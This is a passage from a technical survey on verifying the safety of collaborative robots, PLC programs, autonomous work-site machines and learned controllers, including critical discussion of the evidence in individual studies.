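Thumm and colleagues recorded the movements of six people as each did five tasks in the robot's workspace: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling robot modules. Each of the 30 trials lasted three minutes, and the robot stood still throughout. The researchers then simulated the robot doing its own pick-and-place task under different safety methods and measured its progress as a share of what it would have achieved without any restriction.

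| Method | Progress, blunt tool | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anybody is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anybody is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by reflected mass, person assumed still | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, every contact treated as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
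| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

SARA shield achieved almost the same result with sharp tools, 92.5%. Most possible contacts in these tasks left the person free to move away, so the very low limits for clamping seldom applied.

The gain from classifying contacts is harder to explain for blunt tools, because their energy limits are the same for both types of contact. The rule for several body parts may explain it. If the filter treats every contact as clamping, it may apply the face's much lower limit to a hand near the face.

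People might move differently beside a moving robot, so Thumm and colleagues also ran the tasks with a real robot. The robot made 93.7% of its unrestricted progress with SARA shield and 55.9% with the method that stops at the last moment. These figures are close to the simulated ones, which suggests that recording people beside a stationary robot did not distort the comparison much.

### Testing the energy limits in collisions

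To test clamping, the researchers drove the robot into a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They told the filter that a body part was at the sensor and made five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 measured forces exceeded its limit.

ISO sets no force limit for sharp tools, so Thumm and colleagues calculated one from the energy limit $T$ and the stiffness $k$ of the body part as $F = \sqrt{2kT}$. For an edge that clamps a hand, an energy limit of 0.02 J and a stiffness of 75 N/mm give a force limit of about 55 N. The tests therefore show that the filter kept the force within the calculated limits, but not whether those limits prevent injury.

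SARA shield limits only the first force peak, so a robot that keeps pressing on a clamped hand needs a separate reaction. In these tests, a force sensor triggered that reaction within 100 milliseconds.

To test contacts that leave the body part free to move, the researchers had the robot hit a pendulum. They set energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules, varied the pendulum's mass from 1.1 to 6.1 kg and used the height of its swing to calculate how much energy it had received. In 145 collisions, the energy received never exceeded the limit.

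The energy of a pendulum struck by the robot is a lower bound on the robot's energy at impact, because the pendulum cannot receive more energy than the robot delivers. Thumm and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. The test is still informative if the contact is elastic and the masses are similar, because nearly all of the energy then passes to the pendulum. At higher speeds, however, the pendulum received much less energy than the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suspect that the contact was not elastic. In that case, the robot may have had more energy than the pendulum's swing indicated.

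### Assumptions about the person

The proof requires the tracking system to locate the person within a known error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a laboratory motion-tracking system, which few workshops have. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces SARA shield's prediction of the person's position with one that uses cameras. It sizes the predicted region by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to find a region that contains the true position with a chosen probability. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it may fail if workers move differently from the people in the calibration data.

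The limit of 1.6 m/s comes from a standard for machine safeguards, but someone grabbing at a falling part can move faster. At 2.5 m/s, a hand covers more than 1.1 metres in 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.72 seconds at 1.6 m/s. The robot might then still be moving too fast when the hand reaches it.

Thumm and colleagues also assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so the energy check includes only the robot's speed. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a 0.6 kg hand that hits a stationary robot at 1.6 m/s has about 0.77 joules of kinetic energy, more than the limit of 0.49 joules.

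Finally, somebody must describe every object the robot could clamp a person against. If a worker leaves a toolbox on the bench, the filter may classify a clamping contact as a free one. This error makes little difference with a blunt tool, but with an edged one the filter could allow almost 19 times the safe energy for a hand.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applies the energy limits to a robot in a real factory. The robot's peak energy in the zone where it slows down was 0.295 joules, below the limits for blunt contact with the hands, arms and chest but almost three times the limit for the face. The safety argument is that the robot works at heights between 0.9 and 1.2 metres, where contact with the head is unlikely. This argument is weaker if workers bend down to look at the parts.

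### Training a robot to touch gently

SARA shield treats contact as a possible accident, but in some tasks the robot has to touch the person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small robot arm to pick up objects such as screws from a person's open palm. In simulation, they rewarded the policy for reaching the object and for keeping the force on the hand below 50 newtons, which they take as the threshold of discomfort.

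When Mulkana and colleagues rewarded only reaching the object, the force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated runs. Adding the force reward reduced this to 13%. The final version also discourages jerky motion and large steps close to the hand. It succeeded in about 87% of runs, compared with 33% and 56% for two standard methods of learning under constraints. The researchers report its violation rate as 0.2%, but they count one violation in 1,000 runs, which would be 0.1%.

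Training gives no guarantee, so the real robot also has an energy filter. The filter is a barrier function that keeps $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ below 0.30 joules by reducing the robot's speed without changing its direction. Unlike SARA shield, it does not need to know where the person is, but it restricts the robot even when nobody is near. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also uses barrier functions to keep robots within safety limits.

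Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five objects. A sensor in the robot's wrist measured less than 10 newtons every time and less than 7 in 95% of the trials. This is good evidence of gentle contact in this task, but the participants helped somewhat, as the researchers had told them to be cautious and some adjusted their hands so that the robot could grasp the object. In separate tests, the robot had position errors of several centimetres, and only half of its movements ended within 1 centimetre of the target.

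The filter guarantees much less than these measurements suggest. Mulkana and colleagues assume a moving mass of 0.93 kg, so the filter allows speeds up to 0.80 m/s. In the spring model of ISO/TS 15066, these values give a force of about 133 newtons on a free hand and 212 newtons on a hand resting on a table. Both are below the 280-newton limit used earlier, but far above the 50 newtons that the filter is supposed to guarantee. To keep the force below 50 newtons, the filter would have to limit the speed to about 0.30 m/s for a free hand and 0.19 m/s for a resting one.

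The assumed mass also seems low for an arm with a gripper. If the effective mass were 2 kg, the robot would have about 0.65 joules of kinetic energy at 0.80 m/s, above the 0.49 joules allowed for a hand. The low forces in the experiment therefore probably come from the policy's slow approach, which has not been proven, rather than from the filter.

### One handover, three kinds of evidence

A robot can also stay within every force limit and still fail at its task, for example by dropping the part. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) examined the table-assembly robot, which should release a table leg only when its sensors show that the person is ready. They wanted to know whether at least 95% of handovers succeed, as a factory might require, or at least 60%, which would be enough for research.

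One study examined handovers between a robot and a person using the probabilistic model checker PRISM, a simulator that runs the robot's real control code, and an experiment in which ten people each attempted ten handovers. The methods gave different results at first, and the researchers corrected the model and the simulator until the results agreed.

| Evidence | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
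| Model with guessed sensor accuracy | Almost 100% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Experiment, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Model with measured sensor errors | Almost 100% |
| Same model, one sensor reading per handover | 90.0% |
| With dropped objects added | 88.2% |
| With a software crash added | 88.0% |

Each disagreement revealed a mistake. The model did not include the possibility of the robot dropping the object. The simulator did, but it made the object slip far too often, in 20% of runs, because some of the simulator's physical values were placeholders. The real robot dropped the object in 3 of 100 separate tests.

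In the model, the sensors could also retry for up to 100 seconds, so an error hardly mattered. In the experiment, an error usually persisted, for example because the person pulled too gently throughout the handover. Using the measured error rates did not help until the researchers changed this part of the model.

The final agreement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers took the failure rates from the experiment and the simulation, and the model's result is simply the product of the four success rates:

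$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880.$$

The model therefore does not independently confirm the experiment. But the conclusion that the robot misses the 95% target is sound, because a robot that met the target would do this badly in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments.

The search for disagreements also revealed safety problems. In one of the 500 simulations, the motion planner did not respond in time and the control program crashed, which had not happened in the experiment. In 20 of 98 handovers and 63 of 500 simulations, the robot broke the rule that it must start at restricted speed. PRISM could not have found these violations because the model contains no speeds or distances.

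The evidence is weakest for the requirement that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that the robot meets it, but in the model the person always behaves correctly and the sensors never mistake an unready person for a ready one. Webster and colleagues set that error rate to zero because they had seen no such errors in the experiment, but none could have occurred because every participant was ready in every handover. The simulated people were always ready too, and the simulator's check used the sensor results to determine whether a person was ready, so it could not have detected this error either. Its 53 passes for this requirement apparently came from runs in which a sensor had failed to detect a ready person. To measure the error rate, the researchers would have needed participants who sometimes looked away or did not take hold of the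 table leg.

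## Checking the programs of production lines and machine fleets

A robot arm on a production line usually works alongside many other machines. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer, controls when the conveyors, presses and grippers around the arm can move. PLC programs are ordinary code, but they run in an unusually regular way that suits model checking.

### The PLC cycle

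A PLC repeats three steps for as long as it has power:

1. It reads all its sensors and stores the values.
2. It runs the whole program once, using only the stored values.
3. It sends the results to the motors, valves and other equipment.

A cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026). The stored values stay the same while the program runs, and the equipment receives only the final results. A model checker therefore needs to examine the system only once per cycle.

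Dantas and colleagues model the PLC as an endless loop. Each pass gives the inputs arbitrary values, runs the program once and tests whether the specification holds. The arbitrary values over-approximate what workers, workpieces and faulty sensors can do.

### From a press program to a counterexample

Suppose a press may close only while its guard is shut. The PLC has three inputs: the start button, a switch on the guard, and a sensor that detects when the press has reached the bottom. The output `closing` drives the press down and keeps its value from one cycle to the next unless the program changes it. A first attempt at the program has two lines:

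```
IF start AND guard_shut THEN closing := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF at_bottom            THEN closing := FALSE; END_IF;
```

It looks reasonable, since the press cannot start with the guard open. The specification, tested at the end of each cycle, is

$$G\,(\text{closing} \rightarrow \text{guard\_shut}).$$

A model checker finds a violation in the second cycle:

| Cycle | start | guard_shut | at_bottom | closing |
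|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

The worker starts the press and then opens the guard, and nothing in the program stops the press. A third line repairs this:

```
IF NOT guard_shut THEN closing := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The proof is now short. If the guard is shut at the end of a cycle, the formula is true. If the guard is open, the last line has just set `closing` to false, so the formula is also true. This holds whatever happened in earlier cycles.

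The proof is about the stored value of the guard switch, which can be out of date. If the guard opens just after the PLC has read its inputs, a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle may need almost 20 milliseconds to switch off the output. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers about 3 centimetres in that time, and the press then needs more time to stop. The formula stays true during these delays, so engineers have to account for them separately when they decide how far the guard must be from the press. A switch stuck in the "shut" position also defeats the interlock without violating the formula.

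### PLCverif and the accelerator study

PLCverif is a model-checking tool for programs written in Siemens PLC languages. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used it since 2019 and made it open source in 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*).

One of its most demanding uses was at GSI, a German research centre building the FAIR particle accelerator. A PLC there keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam and its radiation. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how three independent teams divided the work. Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another team at CERN verified it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation had entrusted another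 with verifying a complete safety-critical PLC project.

The program used ready-made Siemens functions whose code is secret. One of them, FDBACK, reports an error if a device does not respond to a command within a set time. To include FDBACK in the proof, the researchers ran it in the Siemens simulator, recorded its outputs in six tables of 25 cycles each, and wrote a substitute of about 100 lines. PLCverif then confirmed that the substitute reproduces the tables. However, if the secret code does something that its manual does not describe and the simulations did not show, the substitute will not do it, and PLCverif will verify a slightly different program from the one that protects people.

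The teams corrected the discrepancies they found, but the paper does not report how many there were, so it is hard to judge how many dangerous errors testing would have missed. Across CERN's PLC projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement. The program did what the engineers wanted, but the written requirement did not fully describe that behavior. For example, the requirements may specify that an output switches on under one condition and off under another, but not what happens when both are true. In a PLC program, the later line overrides the earlier one, so the result depends on the order in which the programmer wrote them.

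Checking one module at a time can also produce false alarms, because a module may fail for an input value that the module before it never sends. Engineers can add an assumption about that input, but someone has to verify the assumption too.

### Proofs for every future cycle

PLCverif's default method is bounded, meaning it searches for violations only within a set number of cycles. A search of 1,000 cycles at 10 milliseconds each covers ten seconds of operation, so it would miss a fault that appears when a counter overflows after a week.

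ESBMC-PLC+ is meant to replace such checks with proofs that cover all cycles. It uses k-induction, which generalises the argument about the press. The tool first proves that the specification holds for the first $k$ cycles, and then that if it has held for any $k$ cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one. The tool also reads ladder diagrams, a graphical notation that resembles relay circuits, which PLCverif cannot read. Dantas and colleagues report that ladder diagrams account for more than 60% of installed programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing.

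PLCverif can produce unbounded proofs too, by passing the program to another model checker, nuXmv. Dantas and colleagues compared nuXmv with their own tool on four programs, each in a safe and a faulty version. These are the times for the safe versions:

| Program | Timers and counters | ESBMC-PLC+ | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0 | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| Bottle filling | 2 | 0.04 s | 86 s |
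| Elevator | 2 | 0.19 s | 86 s |
| Traffic light | 8 | 0.19 s | over 120 s |

The difference comes from the timers. Each can have 32,768 values, so two timers have about a billion combinations. nuXmv's method handles so many combinations poorly, while ESBMC-PLC+ treats a timer's value as a symbol and analyzes all its possible values at once.

This is good evidence for the new method on programs with timers, but it comes from only four small programs, and the researchers used their own translator to produce the nuXmv versions. They did not run PLCverif itself because the two tools accept different languages.

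Two other programs in the study show how a correct tool can give a misleading answer. An earlier version of the tool ignored timers in some ladder diagrams. In a traffic-light program, this left the orange light permanently off, which made every safety property trivially true. The new version includes the timers and proves three properties in 37 milliseconds.

The second program switches from motor A to motor B after a delay. Its two specifications are that the motors never run together, and that motor B never runs while motor A is off. Together, these forbid motor B from ever running. The tool reports a violation of the second specification, which Dantas and colleagues describe as a real safety defect, but the program does what a changeover should do and the fault is in the specification. The written justification, that motor B must not start before motor A has finished starting up, would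 need a different formula.

K-induction also has limits. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) used the same engine to search for hidden malicious code in water-treatment programs. The engine found 149 of 150 cases in one collection. In a later version that included nonlinear arithmetic, it often ran out of time and found only 49%.

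### Correct programs in an unsafe plant

Many plants have several PLCs that exchange messages and act on the same physical process. *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (Lee and Bae, 2025) studies a chemical plant with two tanks, where one PLC pumps water from the first tank to the second and another pumps it back. Suppose the first PLC's specification requires only that it never pump when its own tank is low. Its program could meet that specification and still flood the second tank.

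Delayed messages can cause a further problem. In another of Lee and Bae's models, two rail vehicles approach the same crossing. Each PLC sends the other a message showing whether its vehicle has been ordered to go, and if both have, the second vehicle must wait. If the message arrives too late, the second vehicle may already be moving, even though both programs have followed their rules using the information available.

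Lee and Bae analyse such plants by combining the actual PLC programs with equations for the physical process and upper and lower bounds on message delays. The number of states grows quickly because the steps of different PLCs can occur in many orders. Most of these orders lead to the same result, since a calculation inside one PLC does not affect another until the first PLC sends a message, so the method explores only one order for these internal steps. For the two-tank plant over four cycles, this reduced the search from 37,419 states to 179 and the time from 593 seconds to 1.5.

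The results cover at most ten cycles, and the analysis of one water-treatment model reached the ten-minute time limit at ten cycles. Even at 100 milliseconds per cycle, ten cycles are only one second of operation. Ruling out a tank overflow that takes an hour to develop requires a different argument, such as an invariant for the water levels. The faster version of the analysis also checks the physical limits only at the ends of cycles, which is enough if a water level rises or falls steadily during each cycle but could miss a brief pressure peak. Both versions assume that the delay bounds hold, so they do not cover a network that sometimes loses messages.

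### Programs written by language models

Engineers now also use language models to write PLC programs, which makes it more important to check the programs against a plant. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs such programs in simulated plants. It sets 100 tasks, such as positioning a table or moving a workpiece, and varies the starting states and response times to produce 473 test cases.

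GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, completed 84% of the cases that involved a single function or a single job, but only 25% of those in which independent jobs had to share equipment. In the hardest motion-control tasks, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule. Newer models will probably do better. But a program can pass a check of its syntax and its inputs and outputs and still fail the task, break a safety rule or both, as happened in 37% of the cases that passed.

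Four workflows that add compilers, tests or formal verification to the same language model gave no consistent improvement. Their overall success rates were between 53% and 63%, compared with 61% for a matching run of the model alone. In one workflow, formal verification checked a separate model that the language model had written, so a successful proof established nothing about the final program.

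Another workflow, Agents4PLC, verified properties of the program itself. For the 11 tasks where verification succeeded, the programs completed 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rule. For the 69 tasks where verification ran out of time, the programs completed 148 of 354 cases and broke a safety rule in 85. Kim and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to verification. Verification may help, but it is also likely to finish more often on easy tasks.

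One verified program failed every time. It was meant to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver, but it waited for a sensor to signal that the receiver had the workpiece before opening the gripper. Since the signal could only come after the gripper opened, the program waited forever. The workflow had also generated the properties to be checked, and these contained the same mistake. The verification could not expose the problem because it used arbitrary inputs instead of a model of the plant, which allowed the signal to arrive while the gripper was still holding the workpiece. Arbitrary inputs are a safe simplification for checking that something never happens, but they can hide a failure to make progress.

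Tests can also miss errors if they check the outputs too rarely. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with reference programs after every cycle. Across eight language models and 301 tasks, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Among 157 incorrect programs examined more closely, checking only the last cycle would have missed 98, and checking every fifth cycle would have missed 34. A wrong output that lasts one cycle may be too short to move a heavy press, but it can still trigger a counter or another PLC.

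### A learned optimiser above a verified program

In all these cases the PLC program stays fixed while the plant runs. An adaptive agent can work above it, for example by choosing the next job or the target temperature of a reactor. The agent sends its choice to the PLC as a request, and the program decides whether to carry it out. For a reactor with permitted targets from 20 to 80 °C, the program might calculate

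$$\text{target} = \min(80,\; \max(20,\; \text{request})).$$

The model checker lets the request take any value, just as the hybrid programs for cars let the agent choose any acceleration. A proof that the target stays between 20 and 80 °C therefore holds for every agent.

However, the proof covers only the target temperature, and the actual temperature may differ from it. If the heating overshoots by a tenth of each change, a jump from 20 to 80 °C peaks at 86 °C. To keep the temperature below 85 °C, the program must also limit how far the target can change at once, and choosing that limit requires a model of the reactor. The proof also does not guarantee that anything is produced, since an agent could keep requesting jobs that the program refuses.

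Evidence for this arrangement is thin. There appears to be no published trial, in a plant or a laboratory, that reports figures for a learned optimiser working above a formally verified PLC program. The nearest studies each cover one part of it:

- Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, let a learning agent adjust the parameters of a fixed recipe and of the simple controllers that carry it out. In a simulation of an industrial reactor that makes polymers in batches, the result came close to the performance of an optimal controller. The fixed structure makes the agent's choices easier to inspect, but it is not a verified program.
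- *BALLAST* (2026) places a safety filter between a learning agent and an industrial network. The agent does not optimise production. It keeps changing the network to make attacks harder, and a simulated copy of the plant checks each change before it takes effect. An agent trained without the filter broke the limits up to 12 times per episode at first and still two or three times later on.

When the filter replaces the agent's command with a safe one, *BALLAST* records the agent's original command in the training data with a penalty, so that the agent learns where the limits are. If the penalty were attached to the safe command instead, the agent would learn to avoid that command.

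*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes learning as well suited to choosing targets in processes that engineers understand well, but reports that guarantees for hard limits still need significant research. A verified PLC program could already guarantee at least the limits it can enforce directly, such as interlocks and permitted ranges.

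### Loaders and haulers on work sites

Quarries and construction sites also treat planning and immediate control as separate layers, but their machines move around and meet obstacles. *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, 2020), a thesis at Mälardalen University in Sweden, uses a different model for each layer and applies the models to autonomous wheel loaders from Volvo Construction Equipment.

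The upper layer plans missions, deciding, for example, which loader goes to which pile and in what order. It represents the site as a map of separate locations and uses the timed model checker Uppaal to compute a plan that meets the time limits. As more vehicles join, there are too many states to search, so Gu combines the model checker with reinforcement learning.

The lower layer models continuous movement and an algorithm that steers loaders around obstacles using fields similar to those of magnets. Gu checks this layer with statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs to estimate how likely a violation is. This is weaker than an exhaustive search because violations can be missed. By the calculation used for road tests, 300 random runs without a collision would still be compatible with a collision in 1% of runs.

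Each layer leaves out something the other needs. The mission model does not represent continuous movement, so it omits the detour a loader makes around a parked truck. If the detour takes longer than the plan allows, the loader may avoid the collision but miss its deadline, and the next machine may arrive at a pile that is still occupied. Gu therefore argues that results from the collision-avoidance layer should feed back into mission planning.

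At Volvo's electric quarry site, a central server directs a fleet of autonomous haulers that load, carry, unload and recharge. *Tool Orchestration for Modeling, Verification and Analysis of Collaborating Autonomous Machines* (Mrvaljević, 2020) connects a formal model of this fleet to Volvo's simulator. The model divides the roads into segments and represents each hauler as a message passed from one segment to the next. A model checker can test the minimum distance between machines, measure how much material they move, and look for deadlocks, such as two haulers meeting on a single-lane road and each waiting forever for the segment that the other occupies.

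Mrvaljević built a tool, VMap, that converts the model's map and settings into simulator inputs, and compared the model with the simulator in three cases. One case recreated a counterexample from the model checker in the simulator. The two sets of results were correlated, which suggests that the simple model is useful for comparing site layouts before anyone builds them.

However, this correlation is not enough for a safety proof, which would require the model to over-approximate the behavior of the real haulers, including a loaded one that takes longer to stop on a wet slope. The formal model is two-dimensional and moves machines from segment to segment, whereas the simulator represents the site in three dimensions. The comparison also did not show how closely the model or the simulator matches the machines in the quarry.

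## Checking again after an agent learns or a program changes

A proof covers only the version of an agent or program that was checked. AJPF took between 20 minutes and 12 hours to check the platoon truck's agent. If that agent changed its plans every ten minutes, AJPF would never finish checking one version before the next replaced it.

Engineers can limit an agent to changes they have proved harmless in advance, recheck only the part that changed, compare the new version with the old one, or let the agent change freely behind a fixed safety filter.

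### Changes that cannot break a requirement

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon separates learning steps that always preserve a verified requirement from those that may break it. Each step changes an agent's plan in one place. For example, a robot may tend a milling machine in a repeating cycle. It loads a part, the machine mills it, the spindle stops, and the robot puts the part on a conveyor or a cart. The robot must never reach into the machine while the spindle is turning, and every part it loads must eventually come out.

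| Change to the plan | "Never" requirement | "Eventually" requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the move to the conveyor, keep the cart | Kept | Kept |
| Replace both unloading moves with waiting | Kept | Broken |
| Add a move that takes the part out during milling | Broken | Kept |
| Add a move that mills a finished part again | Kept | Broken, since the robot could repeat it forever |

Deleting a transition removes some of the plan's runs and adds none, so if every run of the old plan met a requirement, every remaining run does too. This is true of any requirement in temporal logic, including "eventually" requirements. Gordon admits that this is surprising, because a deletion can cut the only path from a loaded part to its unloading.

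Suppose the robot deletes both unloading moves and adds nothing. Its plan then has no next step after milling. Gordon's definitions count only endless runs, so this plan has no runs and trivially meets every requirement. The real robot would stand still with the part in the machine. To represent this, the plan needs a waiting move that leads back to the same state. The waiting move, rather than the deletion, breaks the requirement, because it adds an endless run in which the part never comes out. Gordon therefore wants the learner to check that a changed plan still has runs.

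Narrowing the condition for a transition is as safe as deleting the transition. Replacing a transition with waiting is safe for "never" requirements, but only if there is a single plan. In Gordon's example with several plans, a planetary lander must not transmit while a rover is delivering data to it. If the lander keeps transmitting where it used to switch to receiving, the rover may start its delivery anyway, because it follows its own plan. When each agent has its own plan, only deleting and narrowing are safe without a new check.

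### Rechecking only the changed part

Adding a transition or widening the condition on an existing one can break either kind of requirement, so the agent has to check its plan again. Gordon's general method starts this check at the changed transition, since the change cannot affect anything that happens before it.

Widening a condition allows an even quicker test. Suppose every trigger, such as loading a part, must eventually be followed by a response, such as taking it out, and a transition that used to require action $y$ now also accepts action $z$. The change passes the test if $z$ is not a trigger and, if $y$ was a response, $z$ is one too. A change that lets the milling robot wipe the table instead of unloading would fail. Because the test checks only one transition, it takes equally long for plans of any size.

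Gordon measured these methods on groups of three agents with randomly generated plans of 45 states each, which gives a combined plan of $45^3 = 91{,}125$ states. The times are averages of 30 runs.

| Change | Requirement | Full check | Partial check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transition redirected | "never" | 0.40 s | 0.002 s |
| One transition redirected | "eventually" | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| One condition widened | "never" | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
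| One condition widened | "eventually" | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

The speed-up of almost half a billion times in the last row was measured under favourable conditions. All three agents had to follow one combined plan. Gordon also generated the plans so that the trigger never occurred before the change, which made the requirement trivially true at first. The full check probably spent most of its 48 minutes listing violations, an average of 12,553 per run. When redirected transitions caused no violations, the full check took only 0.77 seconds, which would still make the quick test about 130,000 times faster.

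Half of the quick test's results in this experiment were false alarms. A false alarm can make the agent miss a useful change, but it doesn't make the plan unsafe. Gordon argues that this is acceptable because the agent can test a long series of changes in less time than one full check takes.

If a change fails the test, the agent goes back to its previous plan and tries a different change. Gordon leaves the repair of failed plans to future work. Repair matters most when the previous plan no longer works either, for example because the conveyor has broken down. The methods also exclude probabilities and time limits, so they could not recheck a rule such as the one requiring the drone to return to 120 metres within five seconds.

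### Retrained neural networks

Retraining usually changes thousands of numbers in a network slightly, so there is no single changed part to recheck. Both of Gordon's ideas still have counterparts for networks.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for proving in advance that a model meets its specification for every set of parameter values in a region. If training takes the parameters out of this region, the method moves them back into it. The guarantee does not depend on the training data or the learning algorithm.

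For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and makes a car travelling at 25 m/s brake whenever the gap ahead is smaller than $\theta$ metres. If the safe distance is 47.7 metres, every $\theta$ of at least 47.7 is safe. The method raises a trained value of 45 to 47.7 but leaves a value of 52 unchanged.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning. Its region is a box around the original policy, with a permitted interval for each parameter. The policy must choose a safe action in each state, but a yes-or-no condition is hard to use in optimisation. *SafeAdapt* therefore uses probabilities. If $n$ actions are safe in a state, their probabilities must add up to more than

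$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With two safe actions, the sum of their probabilities must exceed 2/3. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while every unsafe action has a probability below 1/3, so the most probable action is safe.

Someone still has to determine which actions are safe in each state. Restricting the agent to those actions also limits what it can learn. A truck with worn brakes may need a policy that the restriction rules out, and the old list of safe actions may no longer be correct for that truck.

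Besides partial rechecking, a verifier can reuse work from the old network's verification. The case splits that worked for the old network are a good starting point for the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced Ivan, a tool that does this. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), such methods require both networks to have the same architecture and similar parameters.

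A newer tool, Olive, uses the old results to search first where a counterexample seems likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, tested it on 1,445 problems from 15 image-classification networks. Olive was clearly faster than earlier tools when a counterexample existed and about as fast as Ivan when the network was safe, so it is most helpful for rejecting a bad update quickly. However, at least some of the altered networks were compressed versions of the originals, with rounded or deleted weights, and retraining on new data could change a network much more.

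Reuse can also cost more time than it saves. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examine templates, which are stored proofs about a network's later layers. If a new query fits a template after layer $k$ of $L$, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If a share $\rho$ of the queries fit, this saves a fraction

$$\rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}$$

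of the work, minus the cost of creating and searching the templates. In a seven-layer network with templates after layer 3 that fit half of the queries, the saving is at most 29%. Das and colleagues found that the share of matching queries varies widely and that templates sometimes slow verification down. Their own tool, which decides whether and where to use templates, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

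These templates and the method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) both speed up related queries about the same network. If retraining changes the later layers, a template about them is no longer valid.

### Comparing an upgraded program with the old one

Deleting a transition is safe because the new plan can do only what the old plan could already do. By the same argument, the old proofs still apply after a larger change if every behaviour of the new program is also a behaviour of the old, verified program.

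Engineers who upgrade a production line often want to know the reverse, whether the new program still does everything the old one did. Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar (2025), in *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach*, check this for sequential function charts, a graphical language for PLC programs. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It translates both programs into Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place and several steps can be active at once.
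2. It cuts each net at its branches and loops, which leaves a finite number of short paths.
3. For each path, it calculates the condition under which the path runs and the path's effect on the program's variables.
4. It looks for a new path, or a combination of new paths, that matches each old path in condition, effect and number of PLC cycles. It ignores variables that exist in only one of the programs.

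If every old path has a match, the new program contains the old one.

In the main example, a robot arm moves parts from one conveyor to another. The upgrade adds a safety-guard sensor, which keeps the arm locked when the guard is not in place, and performs two calculations in parallel instead of in sequence. The tool ignores the new sensor, combines the parallel paths and finds a match for every old path. The branch for a missing guard has no match in the old program, but this is allowed because the check only requires the new program to contain the old program's behaviour.

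For the same reason, this result is not a safety proof. If a programmer had added a branch that moves the arm while the guard is open, the tool could still report that the new program contains the old one. To reuse the old safety proofs, engineers need the old program to contain the new one. The algorithm also checks for this, but does not find it here because of the new guard branch, so engineers would have to verify that branch separately.

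Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar tested their tool on 80 programs from OSCAT, an open-source library, together with upgraded versions. The average check took from 1.4 seconds for the simplest group to 6.1 seconds for the most complex. The tool was about four times as fast as verifAPS, an existing tool for comparing PLC programs. When they inserted three types of fault into the upgrades, their tool detected all three, in 1.2 to 14.1 seconds on average, while verifAPS missed one.

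The tool recognised nearly 90% of the correct upgrades. An engineer has to examine the rest by hand, because an upgrade that fails to match may still be correct. For example, the tool rejects a program that replaces a multiplication with equivalent additions and shifts. It handles only whole numbers and true-or-false values, and it does not support charts nested inside other charts or variables that several parts of a program can change. It also cannot handle timers, which is a serious limitation because many PLC programs use them.

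### Learning inside a fixed filter

If a fixed filter checks every command, nobody has to verify the agent again after it learns. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) combines such a filter with a learned controller for a drone. A conventional controller flies the aircraft using an approximate model, and a policy trained in simulation adjusts 12 estimates of how the real aircraft differs from that model. The policy does not change in flight, and the estimates must stay within fixed bounds.

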